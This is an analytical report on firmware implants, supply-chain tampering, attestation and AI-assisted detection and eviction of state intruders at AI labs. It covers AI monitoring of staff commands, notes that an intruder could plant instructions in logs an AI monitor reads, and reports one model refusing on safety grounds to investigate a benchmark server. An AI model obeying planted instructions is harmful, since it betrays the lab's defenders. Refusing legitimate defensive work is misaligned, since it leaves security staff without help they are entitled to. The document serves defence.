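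LoJax needed a computer whose boot chip had weak or badly configured write protection. According to ESET, Intel's Boot Guard, available on processors since 2013, would have stopped the computer from starting with altered firmware. LoJax would therefore probably fail on a well-configured modern server. But other groups have kept developing firmware implants. In January 2022 Kaspersky described MoonBounce, an implant in the same kind of chip, and attributed it to the Chinese group APT41.

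### Cisco firewalls in 2025 and 2026

*RayInitiator & LINE VIPER* (2025), by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a more recent implant, found on Cisco's ASA 5500-X firewalls. The hackers had rewritten the bootloader, the short program that loads the operating system. The altered bootloader, RayInitiator, changes the operating system in memory as it loads, which lets it change the firewall's main program too. The hackers can then send a specially marked login request that carries further malware, LINE VIPER.

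A firmware upgrade replaces the operating system but leaves the tampered bootloader, which alters the new version as it did the old one. The firewalls NCSC examined had every patch available at the time. LINE VIPER let the hackers' devices skip login checks, recorded the commands administrators typed, and suppressed selected log messages.

These models date from 2012 and lack secure boot, which checks the vendor's signature on each piece of startup software before running it. Cisco's newer firewalls have secure boot, but in April 2026 Cisco announced that the same group had found a way to stay on those too. The new backdoor, FIRESTARTER, survived the upgrade that Cisco had released in September 2025 to fix the flaws the hackers had used to get in. CISA (2026) warned that the hackers could return to a patched device without using those flaws again. Hackread's *Cisco Firewalls Hit by Stealthy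 FIRESTARTER Backdoor* (2026) reports that some had done so as recently as March.

FIRESTARTER, which is not strictly firmware, runs in memory and waits for an orderly restart, according to Cisco's threat research team, Talos. When a restart begins, it saves a copy of itself to disk and adds the copy to the list of programs that run at startup. Once it is running again, it restores the list and deletes the copy. Pulling out the power cord removes it because the power is lost before it can save a copy.

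The hackers may have settled for this more fragile method because secure boot blocked the better one, though Cisco has not said so. If so, secure boot helped, but the hackers still kept their access for about six months after the patch.

Cisco (2026) advises owners to erase the device, reinstall everything, and treat every password, certificate and key on it as compromised. It does not recommend pulling the power cord, which can corrupt the device's disk. Cisco also published a command that searches for the backdoor by name, but warned that the hackers could change the name.

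### Barracuda's advice to replace the hardware

Barracuda Networks sells appliances that scan email for malware. In June 2023 it told customers to replace every compromised appliance "regardless of patch version level" (Krebs on Security, 2023), which security companies almost never advise.

*Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability* (Larsen, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) describes Mandiant's investigation of hackers working for China who had been breaking into Barracuda's email security gateways since October 2022. They got in by sending emails with attachments that exploited a zero-day. Barracuda discovered them on 19 May 2023 and began sending out patches and clean-up scripts within days. By 22 May the hackers had altered their malware to defeat the scripts, and over the next two days they targeted victims in at least 16 countries.

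Outside experts inferred from the advice that the firmware was compromised. Caitlin Condon of the security company Rapid7 wrote that it implied malware at a low enough level to survive a wipe, and Nicholas Weaver of the International Computer Science Institute at Berkeley thought the malware had probably corrupted the firmware. The findings Mandiant published in June do not support that inference. They describe backdoors in ordinary software: separate programs, altered modules of Barracuda's own code, and an addition to the operating system that hid running programs. Barracuda's security chief, Riaz Lakhani, told Cybersecurity Dive that the patch had fully fixed the flaw and that the company recommended replacement "out of an abundance of caution".

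The Barracuda case is therefore a doubtful example of a firmware implant. The company probably replaced the compromised appliances because that was cheaper than proving they were clean. Only about 5 percent of its active appliances showed signs of compromise, so it could afford to replace them for free. An AI server can cost several hundred thousand dollars, so replacement would be a much harder choice for a lab with a vague suspicion about thousands of them.

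The hackers had also prepared for customers to replace their appliances. TechTarget's *Mandiant reveals new backdoors used in Barracuda ESG attacks* (2023) describes a backdoor called Depthcharge, which the hackers rushed onto selected appliances after Barracuda's announcement. Mandiant found it on about 2.6 percent of the compromised devices, including some that belonged to governments and technology companies. The hackers designed it to interfere with restoring from backups, so a customer who loaded the old appliance's saved settings onto a new one risked copying the backdoor too. They had also found passwords in the stored emails and used them to log in to mailboxes, and replacing the appliance would not stop those logins.

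### Supermicro's management controllers

Supermicro makes many of the servers in AI data centres. Their BMCs should accept new firmware only if Supermicro has digitally signed it. In January 2025 the company patched a flaw in the signature check. Ivanov (2025), writing for the firmware security company Binarly, described a way to bypass the patch.

The weakness was in a table that tells the BMC where the parts of a firmware file are. The Hacker News (2025) explains that an attacker could add a fake table in a part of the file that the signature did not cover. The BMC would use the fake table during the check and could then approve a file containing the attacker's code. In other Supermicro products, Binarly found a similar flaw that also defeated the BMC's "root of trust", a separate protection against tampered firmware.

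Supermicro's fix for that second flaw was also incomplete (Ivanov, 2026, *Have you patched?*). According to Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*, the remaining flaw could give an attacker lasting control of the BMC and access to the server's main operating system.

These flaws are weaker evidence of danger than the Cisco case, because there is no sign that anyone has used them. GCVE's *CVE-2025-7937* (2025), an entry in a public register, shows that CISA knew of no exploitation of the fake-table flaw in September 2025, though CISA rated its potential technical impact as "total". The 2025 flaws got medium severity scores of 6.6 and 6.4 out of 10, partly because an attacker needs administrator access to the BMC or must trick an administrator into installing the file. An intruder who has been inside for a year may well have that access, so the scores probably understate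 how useful the flaws would be for keeping a foothold.

Hackers have attacked other companies' BMCs. In December 2021 the Iranian security firm Amnpardaz described a rootkit, a program designed to hide itself, in the management controllers of Hewlett Packard Enterprise servers. When an administrator tried to update the firmware, the rootkit blocked the update and displayed a false success message.

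### Equipment altered before delivery

An intruder can also tamper with a machine before its owner receives it. The best-documented cases are American. In *No Place to Hide* (2014), the journalist Glenn Greenwald published a June 2010 NSA document leaked by Edward Snowden. It described how NSA staff intercepted routers, servers and other network equipment bound for foreign targets, installed implants at a secret location, repacked the boxes and sent them on. One photograph showed staff opening a Cisco box. In one case, an implanted device first made contact after several months.

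The implants could be firmware instead of extra chips. An NSA catalogue that *Der Spiegel* published in December 2013 listed firmware implants for Dell servers and Cisco firewalls, as well as hardware hidden in ordinary-looking USB plugs. Cisco later offered to send equipment for its most sensitive customers to decoy addresses.

The best-known accusation against China has much less evidence behind it. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had added chips about the size of a grain of rice to Supermicro motherboards at factories in China. The boards had supposedly reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Bloomberg said 17 people, nearly all anonymous, had confirmed parts of the story.

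Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's story in unusually specific terms. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's NCSC both said they had no reason to doubt the denials. An investigations firm hired by Supermicro tested sample boards and found no malicious hardware. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware expert whom Bloomberg had quoted by name, said he was uneasy about the story because it matched hypothetical attacks he had described to the reporter.

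Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer version with more sources in 2021, but nobody has publicly produced one of the chips. The researcher Trammell Hudson showed that the attack was feasible in December 2018, when he demonstrated a small implant that altered the firmware a Supermicro BMC read from its memory chip. Still, if almost 30 companies had received such boards, one would probably have turned up by now, so the story is not good evidence of hardware implants in any AI lab.

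### Chinese parts in AI data centres

Harris and Harris argue that a national AI project built with today's parts could have Chinese "trojan horses" in its data centres. They interviewed more than 100 specialists and toured a data centre with former special forces operators. They also allege that Chinese spies have penetrated the labs, but that claim does not depend on hardware.

The authors report that China supplies many of the transformers, generators and cooling parts in American data centres. They also report that a single Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70 percent of the world's BMC chips, and that Nvidia's DGX servers use them. These facts show how much damage a compromised supplier could do, but not that any supplier is compromised. The authors write that we "should expect" ASPEED to be a Chinese target already. That is a reasonable guess about China's priorities, but they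 offer no evidence of a tampered chip.

They say that people have found backdoor electronics in Chinese-made electrical transformers, linking to a Christian Broadcasting Network story. Even if this is right, such a backdoor would help with sabotage, which is a different problem from stealing model weights.

The authors also saw a live demonstration of an attack that reconstructed the design of a small AI model from the power consumption of the hardware running it. The demonstration did not involve a tampered component, and a model's design gives an attacker far less than its weights would.

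*Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Perrigo's article for TIME, describes two more incidents that the report attributes to interviews. In one, attackers stole intellectual property from a large American company's AI data centre. In the other, an attack on an unnamed component could have shut down a similar site for months. Neither account mentions a part that arrived already compromised. The public version of the report also blacks out many technical details, including what an attacker could do with a BMC, so outsiders can't check the most alarming passages. The report makes a good case for buying BMCs from more than one supplier, but it doesn't help much to estimate the chance that a lab's servers already contain an implant.

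### How a machine proves what it started with

Since reinstalling is not enough, a lab needs a way to check the firmware itself. The main method is measured boot followed by attestation. It relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints that software can compute from any file and that change if even one bit does.

1. When the server starts, a small piece of code that an intruder cannot rewrite runs first. It computes the hash of the boot firmware.
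2. It sends this hash to a security chip. The chip keeps a running value and has no command for setting that value freely. It can only mix in another hash: new value = H(old value, new hash), where H is the hash function.
3. The boot firmware hashes the bootloader, sends the result to the chip and only then starts the bootloader. The bootloader does the same for the operating system.
4. A separate computer sends the chip a random number. The chip signs this number together with its running value, using a secret key that stays inside the chip. The random number prevents an intruder from replaying an old answer.
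5. The other computer checks the signature and compares the running value with the one that approved software would produce.

This works because a bootloader's hash becomes part of the running value before the bootloader runs, and a malicious bootloader has no practical way to remove it afterward. The check should therefore expose an altered bootloader like RayInitiator, as long as the firewall has the necessary chip and someone looks at the result.

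The whole chain depends on the first code that runs. If that code is in a rewritable chip, an intruder can replace it with code that reports the hash of the original firmware. Secure Boot had a similar weakness against LoJax because it started by trusting the contents of the boot chip, which included LoJax. Boot Guard avoids this by anchoring the check in the processor's hardware.

Attestation also covers only the parts that have been measured. Nvidia's recent accelerators can attest to their own firmware, but a clean result from the main processor is little evidence about the BMC or a network card. The result also applies only to the moment of startup, and AI servers can run for months without a restart. If an intruder changes a program in memory during that time, as LINE VIPER does, the startup measurements stay the same.

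Someone with physical access to a server may be able to forge its attestation reports. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted an attestation key from an Intel processor using a device costing under $1,000 attached to the server's memory. This is a serious problem if the attacker has handled the server in transit, but much less of one if they are working remotely.

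Security specialists treat this as unfinished work. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts in AI and security to rank what the field should do next. Confidential computing, which relies on attestation and protects data while a processor works on it, ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for model weights ranked eighth.

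### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

Even perfect attestation shows only that a machine is running the software its owner approved, which is usually the vendor's version. If hackers tampered with that software at the vendor, as they did at SolarWinds, its hashes will match the approved ones and attestation will not detect the tampering.

Ken Thompson, co-creator of Unix, used his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* to explain how deep this problem can go. His example was a compiler, which turns programmers' source code into the machine code that computers run.

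Suppose an attacker changes a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program. Anyone who reads the compiler's source code can see this trick, so the attacker adds a second one that makes the compiler insert both tricks whenever it compiles a new version of itself. The attacker compiles this version once and then deletes both tricks from the source. The source code is now clean, but the compiled compiler still contains both tricks and will insert them into every new compiler that people build with it.

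Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that tampering gets harder to detect at lower levels of the machine, which is one reason firmware attracts patient intruders.

The SolarWinds hackers used a simpler version of the idea. They put a program on the company's build server that swapped in a backdoored source file during compilation and then restored the original. A programmer who reviewed the stored source code afterwards would have found nothing wrong.

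The computer scientist David A. Wheeler published a reply in 2005 and developed it in his 2009 doctoral thesis. His method, diverse double-compiling, needs a second compiler from an independent source. In what follows, A is the suspect compiler, S is its source code and T is the independent compiler.

1. Compile S with T to get a new compiler, B. B will differ from A byte for byte because T writes machine code in its own way, but it should behave as S specifies.
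2. Compile S again, this time with B, to get C.
3. Compare C with A. If A is honest and was built from S with itself, the two files should be identical.

If A contains Thompson's trick, A and C will differ, because T never inserted the trick. To avoid detection, the attacker would need to have planted a matching trick in T. Wheeler tested the method on real compilers, including the widely used GCC, and on a deliberately corrupted one, which the method exposed.

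The method needs a compiler that always produces the same bytes from the same source. A match shows only that a program corresponds to its source code, so someone still has to read the source. Customers can't use the method on most firmware because the vendor keeps the source secret. Open projects such as OpenBMC, which provides firmware for management controllers, are an exception. A lab could read OpenBMC's code, build it with different tools and compare the results.

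### What a stronger model adds

A lab with a better model could do much more of this checking. Few people are good at analysing firmware, and a large fleet of servers may run dozens of versions from many suppliers. A model can read machine code without the source and compare thousands of firmware files. It could spot an extra module like the one LoJax added, or look for suspicious behaviour in a vendor's official release, which would pass attestation.

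A stronger model can also make Wheeler's method less work. Writing an independent compiler used to be a large project, but in early 2026 a researcher at Anthropic had a team of Claude agents write one that could build the Linux kernel. A model would have had a good chance of finding the holes in Supermicro's fixes before Supermicro shipped them. That would protect only against future intrusions, since closing a hole does not clean a BMC that an intruder has already changed. But reading firmware can reveal old footholds, so a lead in AI helps against past intrusions here too.

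Getting a true copy of the firmware to analyze is difficult. Investigators usually run a program on the server that copies the chip's contents, but a low-level implant may control what that program receives. Several of the intruders in these cases interfered with what administrators saw. LINE VIPER hid its recordings of network traffic from the command that lists them, and Larsen and colleagues warned that lists of running programs on a Barracuda appliance might leave out the malware. If an implant supplies a clean copy of an altered chip, even a perfect analysis of that copy will miss the alteration.

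A technician can get around this by shutting the server down, opening it and reading the chip with a separate device. The check then no longer depends only on the suspect machine, as in Wheeler's method. But this takes time, and checking a sample gives little reassurance if the intruder altered only a few chosen servers. If a state has altered 10 of 20,000 servers and the lab opens 200 at random, the lab has about a 90 percent chance of missing all 10. It would do better to check every server that holds the weights or issues credentials, since a state would probably target those.

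An altered chip or an added component may leave nothing unusual in the firmware. Finding it takes X-ray or microscope images, and a trustworthy board or design to compare them with. A model could compare the images, but someone still has to take them.

The lab should also run the analysis on computers it has no reason to suspect. Its strongest model normally runs on the same kind of servers it would be checking, and an implant in one of them could in principle alter the files or the model's answers. No public case shows an intruder doing this, but separate machines are a cheap precaution.

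Defenders can sometimes find an implant without inspecting the device, because an implant that steals data or receives commands usually has to communicate. CyberScoop reports that CISA discovered FIRESTARTER on a federal agency's firewall after network monitoring showed suspicious connections. CISA then ordered agencies to submit snapshots of their firewalls' memory for analysis.

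## Finding an intruder who is already there, with and without AI

CISA found FIRESTARTER because someone was watching the firewall's connections. An intruder can stay for years in a network that nobody watches. Investigators call the time between an intruder's entry and discovery the dwell time, and the most widely quoted figures come from Google's Mandiant. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median dwell time of 14 days for the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before.

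A lab may still need to worry about a break-in from two years ago, because the median dwell time of about two weeks combines spies with criminals, and many criminals reveal themselves. A ransomware gang locks the victim's files and then has to make itself known to demand money. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), a summary for executives, the attackers themselves told the victim in 44 percent of ransomware cases. Spies have no reason to do this, and the median for espionage cases was 122 days.

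The 122-day median includes only espionage intrusions that someone noticed and called Mandiant about. A group that broke in during 2023 and is still unnoticed has no recorded dwell time, so it doesn't raise the median. The true figure for state intruders is almost certainly longer, but nobody can say how much longer because undiscovered intrusions can't be counted.

For the same reason, a rising median isn't always bad news. Mandiant attributes this rise to the number of espionage cases and cases of North Koreans getting hired as remote IT workers. But the median would also rise if labs started using AI to find three-year-old intrusions, and that would make the labs safer.

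Victims seem to be getting better at noticing break-ins. They found the first evidence themselves in 52 percent of the 2025 cases, up from 43 percent in 2024. In the rest, an outsider or the attackers told them.

### The BRICKSTORM campaign

*Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes break-ins at American law firms, software companies and other technology businesses. Mandiant suspects a China-linked group it calls UNC5221. The intruders used a backdoor named BRICKSTORM and stayed undetected for 393 days on average.

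It managed this largely by choosing machines that nobody watched. Companies install detection software on their laptops and servers, which records what programs do and raises an alert about suspicious activity. Most appliances, such as firewalls and VPN gateways, can't run this software. Security teams often lack a complete list of their appliances and don't collect logs from them.

The hackers probably captured an administrator's password from a compromised appliance. They used valid credentials to log in to vCenter, a program that manages a company's virtual machines (simulated computers that can share one physical server). In at least two cases they then used vCenter to copy whole servers, including domain controllers and password vaults. The original servers had detection software, but the hackers never switched the copies on, so the copied software never ran. In one log that Mandiant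 published, the hackers deleted the copy of a domain controller less than half an hour after making it.

In five lines, the vCenter log recorded an administrator's account copying one of the most sensitive machines in the company and then destroying the copy. Anyone who read those lines would have had good reason to ask what was going on. This matters for the argument about AI because a tireless reader with average judgement would have been enough to raise that question.

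The hackers were also watching the defenders. At one victim, they installed a new copy of BRICKSTORM after the investigation had begun and set it to stay silent until a date months later. An investigator who monitored network traffic for a few weeks could easily have concluded that the group was gone.

Much of this would suit a group that wanted to steal from an AI lab. The hackers read the mailboxes of developers and system administrators, and they used valid passwords to download source code. The Stack's *SaaS firms urged to threat hunt for BRICKSTORM* quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, who expected many organisations that searched for the hackers to find that they had been in the network for some time.

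### Why valid credentials are hard to spot

Copying a server through vCenter is an example of living off the land, because it uses an administrator's account and a standard feature of the company's own software. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that broke into American utilities, relied on living off the land even more heavily.

Traditional security software compares files and internet addresses with lists of known bad ones, so it can miss an intruder who logs in with a valid password. Mandiant never saw the BRICKSTORM hackers use the same malware file or control address against two victims, so the lists were even less useful against them.

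The defender has to look for ordinary actions in unusual places. Yoder and colleagues recommend checking whether an appliance has contacted an internet address that doesn't belong to its maker, or logged in to someone's desktop computer. They also suggest looking for accounts created and deleted soon afterwards. Most of these signs can have innocent explanations. A VPN gateway may log in to a server to look someone up in the staff directory, and a vulnerability scanner logs in to nearly everything.

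Rough arithmetic shows why this takes so much work. Suppose a lab's systems record 10 million logins a month, of which 20 are an intruder's, and the lab has a test that catches all 20 but wrongly flags one legitimate login in 1,000. The test will raise about 10,000 false alarms a month, or 500 for every real one. If each takes half an hour to check, the lab needs about 30 full-time staff, who will spend nearly all their time checking legitimate logins. In practice, a team of five checks the alarms that look most suspicious, and an intruder who behaves like an ordinary administrator ranks near the bottom of the list.

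This problem may be worse at AI labs than at most organizations, because their own AI agents also log in to machines and run commands at all hours. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that AI-related security alerts rose 685 percent between February and June 2026, and that 94.1 percent of them were noise.

### When the logs disappear first

Many organisations keep logs for 90 days. If they discover an intruder who has been inside for 393 days, the logs from the first 303 days are gone. In many of the BRICKSTORM cases, Mandiant couldn't work out how the hackers had got in because the evidence had expired long before anyone looked for it.

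Intruders also destroy evidence on purpose. Mandiant has seen them clear system logs and disguise when they changed files. In several BRICKSTORM cases, the hackers had removed the backdoor, and investigators learned of it only by examining old backups of the machine.

Without those records, the victim can't tell which entry point to close or which passwords the intruder saw. Mandiant warns that companies in this position may have to assume, and publicly disclose, the worst case. A lab might find a backdoor on an appliance next to the machines that hold its model weights and never learn whether anyone copied the weights.

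A stronger model can't read a log that no longer exists, but it may find evidence elsewhere, because a network keeps many records and they expire at different times. Windows servers have a little-known access log that often goes back much further than the main one. Backups can preserve a copy of a machine from before the intruder deleted the evidence, and Mandiant knows of several customers who found BRICKSTORM by scanning their backups. Searching two years of backups and rarely used logs in a dozen formats is the sort of job that human teams put off and an AI agent could start right away.

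The standard remedy is to copy every log immediately to central storage, where an intruder on the original machine can't delete it, and to keep the copies for much longer than 90 days. The storage system should also raise an alarm when a machine stops sending logs. This works well from the day the lab sets it up, but it can't recover logs lost before then.

### Shlegeris's case for cheap AI labour

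A human team could not investigate all of the 10,000 false alarms, but a lab with plenty of AI agents could. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made a similar argument in 2024 in *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*. He argued that AI would help security by hardening software, as people usually expect, and also by making some good policies practical that have always taken too much human labour.

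One way to find an intruder is to investigate whatever looks suspicious. The main limit has been the time it takes to understand why something happened, and AI would remove most of that time. Another way is to monitor everything. When an employee types a command, an AI would see the command and its context. If the command looked very suspicious, the AI would block it and alert a colleague. If it looked slightly odd, the AI would mark it for later review.

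AI could also keep permissions narrow. Security specialists agree that people and programs should be able to do only what their work requires, but writing such detailed rules is miserable work. Shlegeris says that SELinux, a set of tools that can enforce these rules on Linux, is so annoying to configure that hardly anyone outside the military uses it. An AI could write a hundred lines of rules for one script, run it, see what broke and try again. The lab could even take dangerous permissions away from staff altogether and have engineers ask an AI administrator, in plain English, to do the tasks that need them.

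Shlegeris was thinking mainly of disloyal employees, but noted that most outsiders have to impersonate an insider first, so the proposals also apply to intruders who are already inside. If an intruder stole an engineer's password in 2024 and uses it tomorrow, the monitor will read the commands they issue. Narrow permissions help even if nobody ever notices the theft, because a password that used to open 200 systems might now open three. This is containment, which means limiting what an intruder can reach without removing them, and it works the same way however long ago the break-in happened.

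Shlegeris was "very unsure" whether all this would radically reduce the overall risk, and wrote that labs weren't planning such measures at the time.

### Two objections

One commenter on Shlegeris's post agreed that AI could help greatly with monitoring but warned that collecting the right logs is a huge investment. Many organisations don't record which internet addresses their machines look up, because there are too many lookups to store. Detection software doesn't record every file a program opens, since that would slow the machine down. An intruder who knows that the lab monitors one command line can use a different one. The commenter concluded that AI won't help an organisation that doesn't collect the right logs.

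BRICKSTORM supports this, since the group stayed on the machines with the poorest records. Anthropic's May update on Glasswing also listed comprehensive logs among the basic defences that matter more now that AI finds flaws so quickly. But companies throw logs away partly because nobody would have time to read them. If an AI can read all of them, they become worth paying to keep, so I expect the gap in records to shrink at any lab that takes the problem seriously.

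The same commenter doubted that managing permissions would be easy. To do it well, a company has to change how people work so that they need fewer privileges, and staff at a lab in a hurry may threaten to leave for a competitor if security slows them down. AI might help if asking it to do a task is quicker than doing the task by hand.

Another commenter objected that the security system would itself become the best target, because an AI that reads every message and can block any command has enormous power over the company. An intruder who gained control of it could delete evidence, rewrite logs or frame the employee who had noticed something wrong. The commenter added that a lab can test whether a new model is more capable than the last one but has no such test for a security design, which has to hold against every possible attack.

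This has happened with ordinary software. The SolarWinds product that carried the 2020 backdoor was a network monitoring tool, so customers had given it wide access. The danger is greater if the intruder is already inside when the lab installs the new system, because they can watch the installation and read the staff's emails about it.

A lab can reduce the danger by only letting the AI read copies of the logs on separate machines and raise an alarm. A model that can't delete or block anything is much less useful to an intruder, but it also can't stop a theft in progress. An intruder could still try to fool it by planting instructions in text that it will read. Shlegeris suggested hiding from the model any text that the suspect could have written freely. Shlegeris also argued that a spy can't practise against a private system, since the first failed attempt may get them caught. This argument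 is more convincing for an employee, who can be fired, than for a foreign group. The BRICKSTORM hackers usually kept two or more compromised appliances in reserve, so losing one would not have ended the operation.

### How well models investigate

Researchers have tested models on several parts of this work, and the scores depend heavily on how strong a hint the model gets at the start.

Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025), in *ExCyTIn-Bench*, gave models the logs of a fictional company, Alpine Ski House, against which they had staged eight attacks modelled on real ones. Each question describes an alert and asks for a fact that the model can find only by following a trail through 57 tables of logs. A correct answer earns 1 point. A wrong answer can still earn 0.4 points if it contains a finding from the step just before the answer, and less for findings from earlier steps.

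Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average score, 0.606, followed by GPT-5.1 at 0.582. GPT-4o, which is about 18 months older than either, scored 0.293. GPT-5 led an earlier round, reported by SC Media, with 56.2 percent. The top two models both date from November 2025, so today's best would very probably do better. The models did much worse on some attacks than on others. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.825 on the takeover of an email account but only 0.514 on a five-day intrusion in which the attackers stole the key that signs a company's logins. The second attack is much closer to what the SolarWinds hackers did.

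The researchers also removed the alerts, to imitate an attacker who had set none off. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.260 to 0.213, and to 0.184 when it had to search all 44 days of logs instead of the period around one attack. This supports the commenter who said that monitoring needs a good foundation, though part of the drop occurred because the researchers wrote the questions from the alerts. Better instructions made a bigger difference than losing the alerts did. With the alerts in place, worked examples and rules learned from earlier attempts raised GPT-4o's score from 0.260 to 0.390.

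In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to finding an old foothold. They broke into ten cloud servers, saved a copy of each disk, and asked 23 models to work out what had happened and how to repair it. Between 30 and 40 percent of the actions in these attacks had set off alerts, and the rest had left only traces on the disk.

One of the scored tasks was finding the attackers' ways of staying in. A conventional scanner scored 2.1 percent, while the models scored between 38 and 79 percent, with Qwen3.7 Max the highest. This is the clearest measured evidence that AI can help against an intrusion that has already happened. But the models tended to follow the alerts they had and seldom searched the rest of the disk unprompted, so they often missed changes that had left no running program or network traffic. No model found and fixed everything on any of the ten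 servers.

The servers were also easier to investigate than servers hacked by a state would be. Wang and colleagues modelled them on 372 real compromised machines, and in most of the attacks the intruder ended up using the server to mine cryptocurrency, which is easy to notice. The models were also told that each server had been hacked. Claude Opus 4.7, the best model overall, refused on safety grounds to investigate one of the ten servers, which involved a self-spreading program. A lab could presumably lift that restriction for its own security staff.

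In *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026) tested how well five AI models could find an attack with no clue to start from. They gave the models between 75,000 and 135,000 raw Windows log records and asked for the exact time of every malicious event. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly flagged only 3.8 percent of these events. Kumar, chief executive of the security company Simbian, told MSSP Alert (*New Simbian benchmark shows cyber defense limits of AI models*) that an attacker has a clear target, while a defender has "partial trails of the attacker at best".

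That figure probably makes models look worse at hunting than they are. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn't ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* notes that each hunt allowed only 50 database queries, and a lab looking for spies could run millions. Simbian also sells AI security products, so it benefits if bare models look inadequate. Most importantly, a defender doesn't need to flag every malicious event. Flagging one in 25 could be enough to start an investigation that finds the rest, if that flag isn't buried among false ones.

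Field reports provide less evidence than the tests. The thief behind the bank transfer that Mythos Preview helped stop did little to stay hidden.

### Does it have to be the best model?

A lab's head start matters here only if its private model finds intruders that a public one would miss. Two tests give some reason to doubt that it would. On SecRespond, a Chinese model scored best at finding footholds. Microsoft's *CTI-REALM* tests whether a model can turn a written report about hackers' methods into a working rule for detecting them, which is what Yoder and colleagues want defenders to do with BRICKSTORM. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) compared 26 models on this test. GLM-5.3-flash came first with 0.74, Kimi K3 second with 0.72, and Claude Opus 5 fifth with 0.69.

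Those differences are small, and neither ExCyTIn-Bench nor SecRespond included Mythos Preview or anything stronger. A much more capable model would probably be better at this work. Still, much of the benefit seems to come from connecting any good model to the logs and letting it run for a long time. A lab that did this with last year's model would be better off than one that used its newest model only to look for bugs.

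A private model has one clear advantage. A state can download Kimi K3, feed it records of its own hackers' activity and adjust the hackers' habits until the model no longer detects them, but it can't do this with a model it doesn't have.

### What a clean search is worth

If a lab searches its logs with an excellent model and finds nothing, how reassured it should be depends on how many footholds the logs could have shown.

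This example uses invented numbers. Of 100 labs in the same position, 30 have an intruder with a foothold. At 20 of those 30, a good enough investigator could find evidence in the logs. The other 10 have no such evidence because the logs have expired, the intruder is on an appliance that keeps none, or the foothold is in firmware. Every lab runs a search that catches 80 percent of the footholds visible in the logs and never raises a false alarm.

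The search finds 16 intruders. The other 84 labs get a clean result, but 14 of them still have an intruder. The search missed four of these and could not have detected the other 10. A lab with a clean result therefore has a 16.7 percent chance (14 in 84) of still having an intruder, down from 30 percent before the search.

If every lab had a perfect model, the model would find all 20 visible intruders, and the other 80 labs would get a clean result. Ten of those 80 would still have an intruder, so the chance that a lab with a clean result has one would be 12.5 percent. Further reasoning about the same logs cannot lower that chance.

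Let v be the chance of a visible foothold, h the chance of a hidden one, and d the share of visible footholds that the search catches. If the search finds nothing, the chance that a foothold is still there is (h + v(1 − d)) / (1 − vd). A better model raises d, while a new sensor, such as a log collector on an appliance that never had one, moves some of h into v. The last column of the table shows the result if new sensors make 8 of the 10 hidden footholds visible.

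| Share of visible footholds caught | Chance of a foothold after a clean search, existing logs | The same, with new sensors |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22.2% | 18.6% |
| 80% | 16.7% | 9.8% |
| 100% | 12.5% | 2.8% |

The imperfect search with new sensors leaves less risk than the perfect search without them, so a lab that already has a good model should probably spend any additional money on logs first.

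A stronger model may find a pattern in records that everyone had thought useless, such as a slight change in the hours at which an account is active, so only eight of the 10 hidden cases might turn out to have been hidden. A new log collector, though, records only what happens after someone installs it. If the foothold is a backdoor set to stay inactive until next spring, the collector has nothing to record until then, and the lab would have to inspect the device itself.

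In the example, the search finds 16 of the 30 intruders, and the SecRespond results suggest that catching a good share of visible footholds is realistic, at least when the intruder is an ordinary criminal. AI can therefore help against intruders who are already inside, contrary to the claim that early access helps only against future intrusions. The claim is closer to the truth about the lab's lead over public models. If a public model would have found 14 of the 16, the lab's private model adds two. The claim also holds for the 10 intruders who left no record, until they do something that a sensor can see.

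## How an eviction is carried out and why intruders return

A state attacker usually has several footholds. If the security team deletes a backdoor as soon as a search finds it, the other footholds remain and the attacker learns that someone is looking for them. Deleting the backdoor at once is often the right response to an ordinary criminal.

The most detailed public procedure for removing a state attacker is CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021). CISA wrote it for US federal agencies where the SolarWinds hackers had moved from the original backdoor into the rest of the network. It divides the work into preparation, eviction and monitoring, and agencies have to complete the steps in order. CISA's *Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021), a short brief for leaders,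 warned that the hackers had made backdoors "to enable their return" and that removing them would be costly.

### Preparing out of the intruder's sight

The team starts by working out how much of the network the intruder might control. CISA's boundary includes every computer that shares a login system, or even a single account, with an affected SolarWinds server, whether or not that computer is known to be infected. The team lists the credentials that were on the server, then the systems those credentials opened. If an agency can't confirm that all of this access was legitimate, it has to assume the intruder has the highest administrative privileges on that server.

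CISA warned that if hackers have administrative powers or have forged logins, repairing individual machines and accounts will probably not remove them. It said a full rebuild is the safest course in many cases.

The team can't discuss any of this by company email or chat, because the intruder may be reading both. CISA told agencies to keep their plans off every compromised system. Personal accounts are a poor substitute. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a February 2024 advisory about the Chinese group Volt Typhoon, reports that the hackers sometimes targeted the personal email of key IT staff once they were inside. It is probably safest to meet in person and buy new laptops and phones that have never connected to the company's network. Staff at an AI lab will be tempted to ask the lab's own model for help, but they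 should avoid this too, because the records of those conversations may be on the network they are trying to clean.

Meanwhile the team prepares the network by removing firewall rules that nobody can justify, reducing the number of machines that can reach the internet, and collecting more detailed logs. It also has to track down every laptop, because one that is switched off at someone's home will miss the changes. CISA suggested confining such machines to a small isolated network until they are updated. An attentive intruder could notice some of these preparations, so the team can't spread them over many months.

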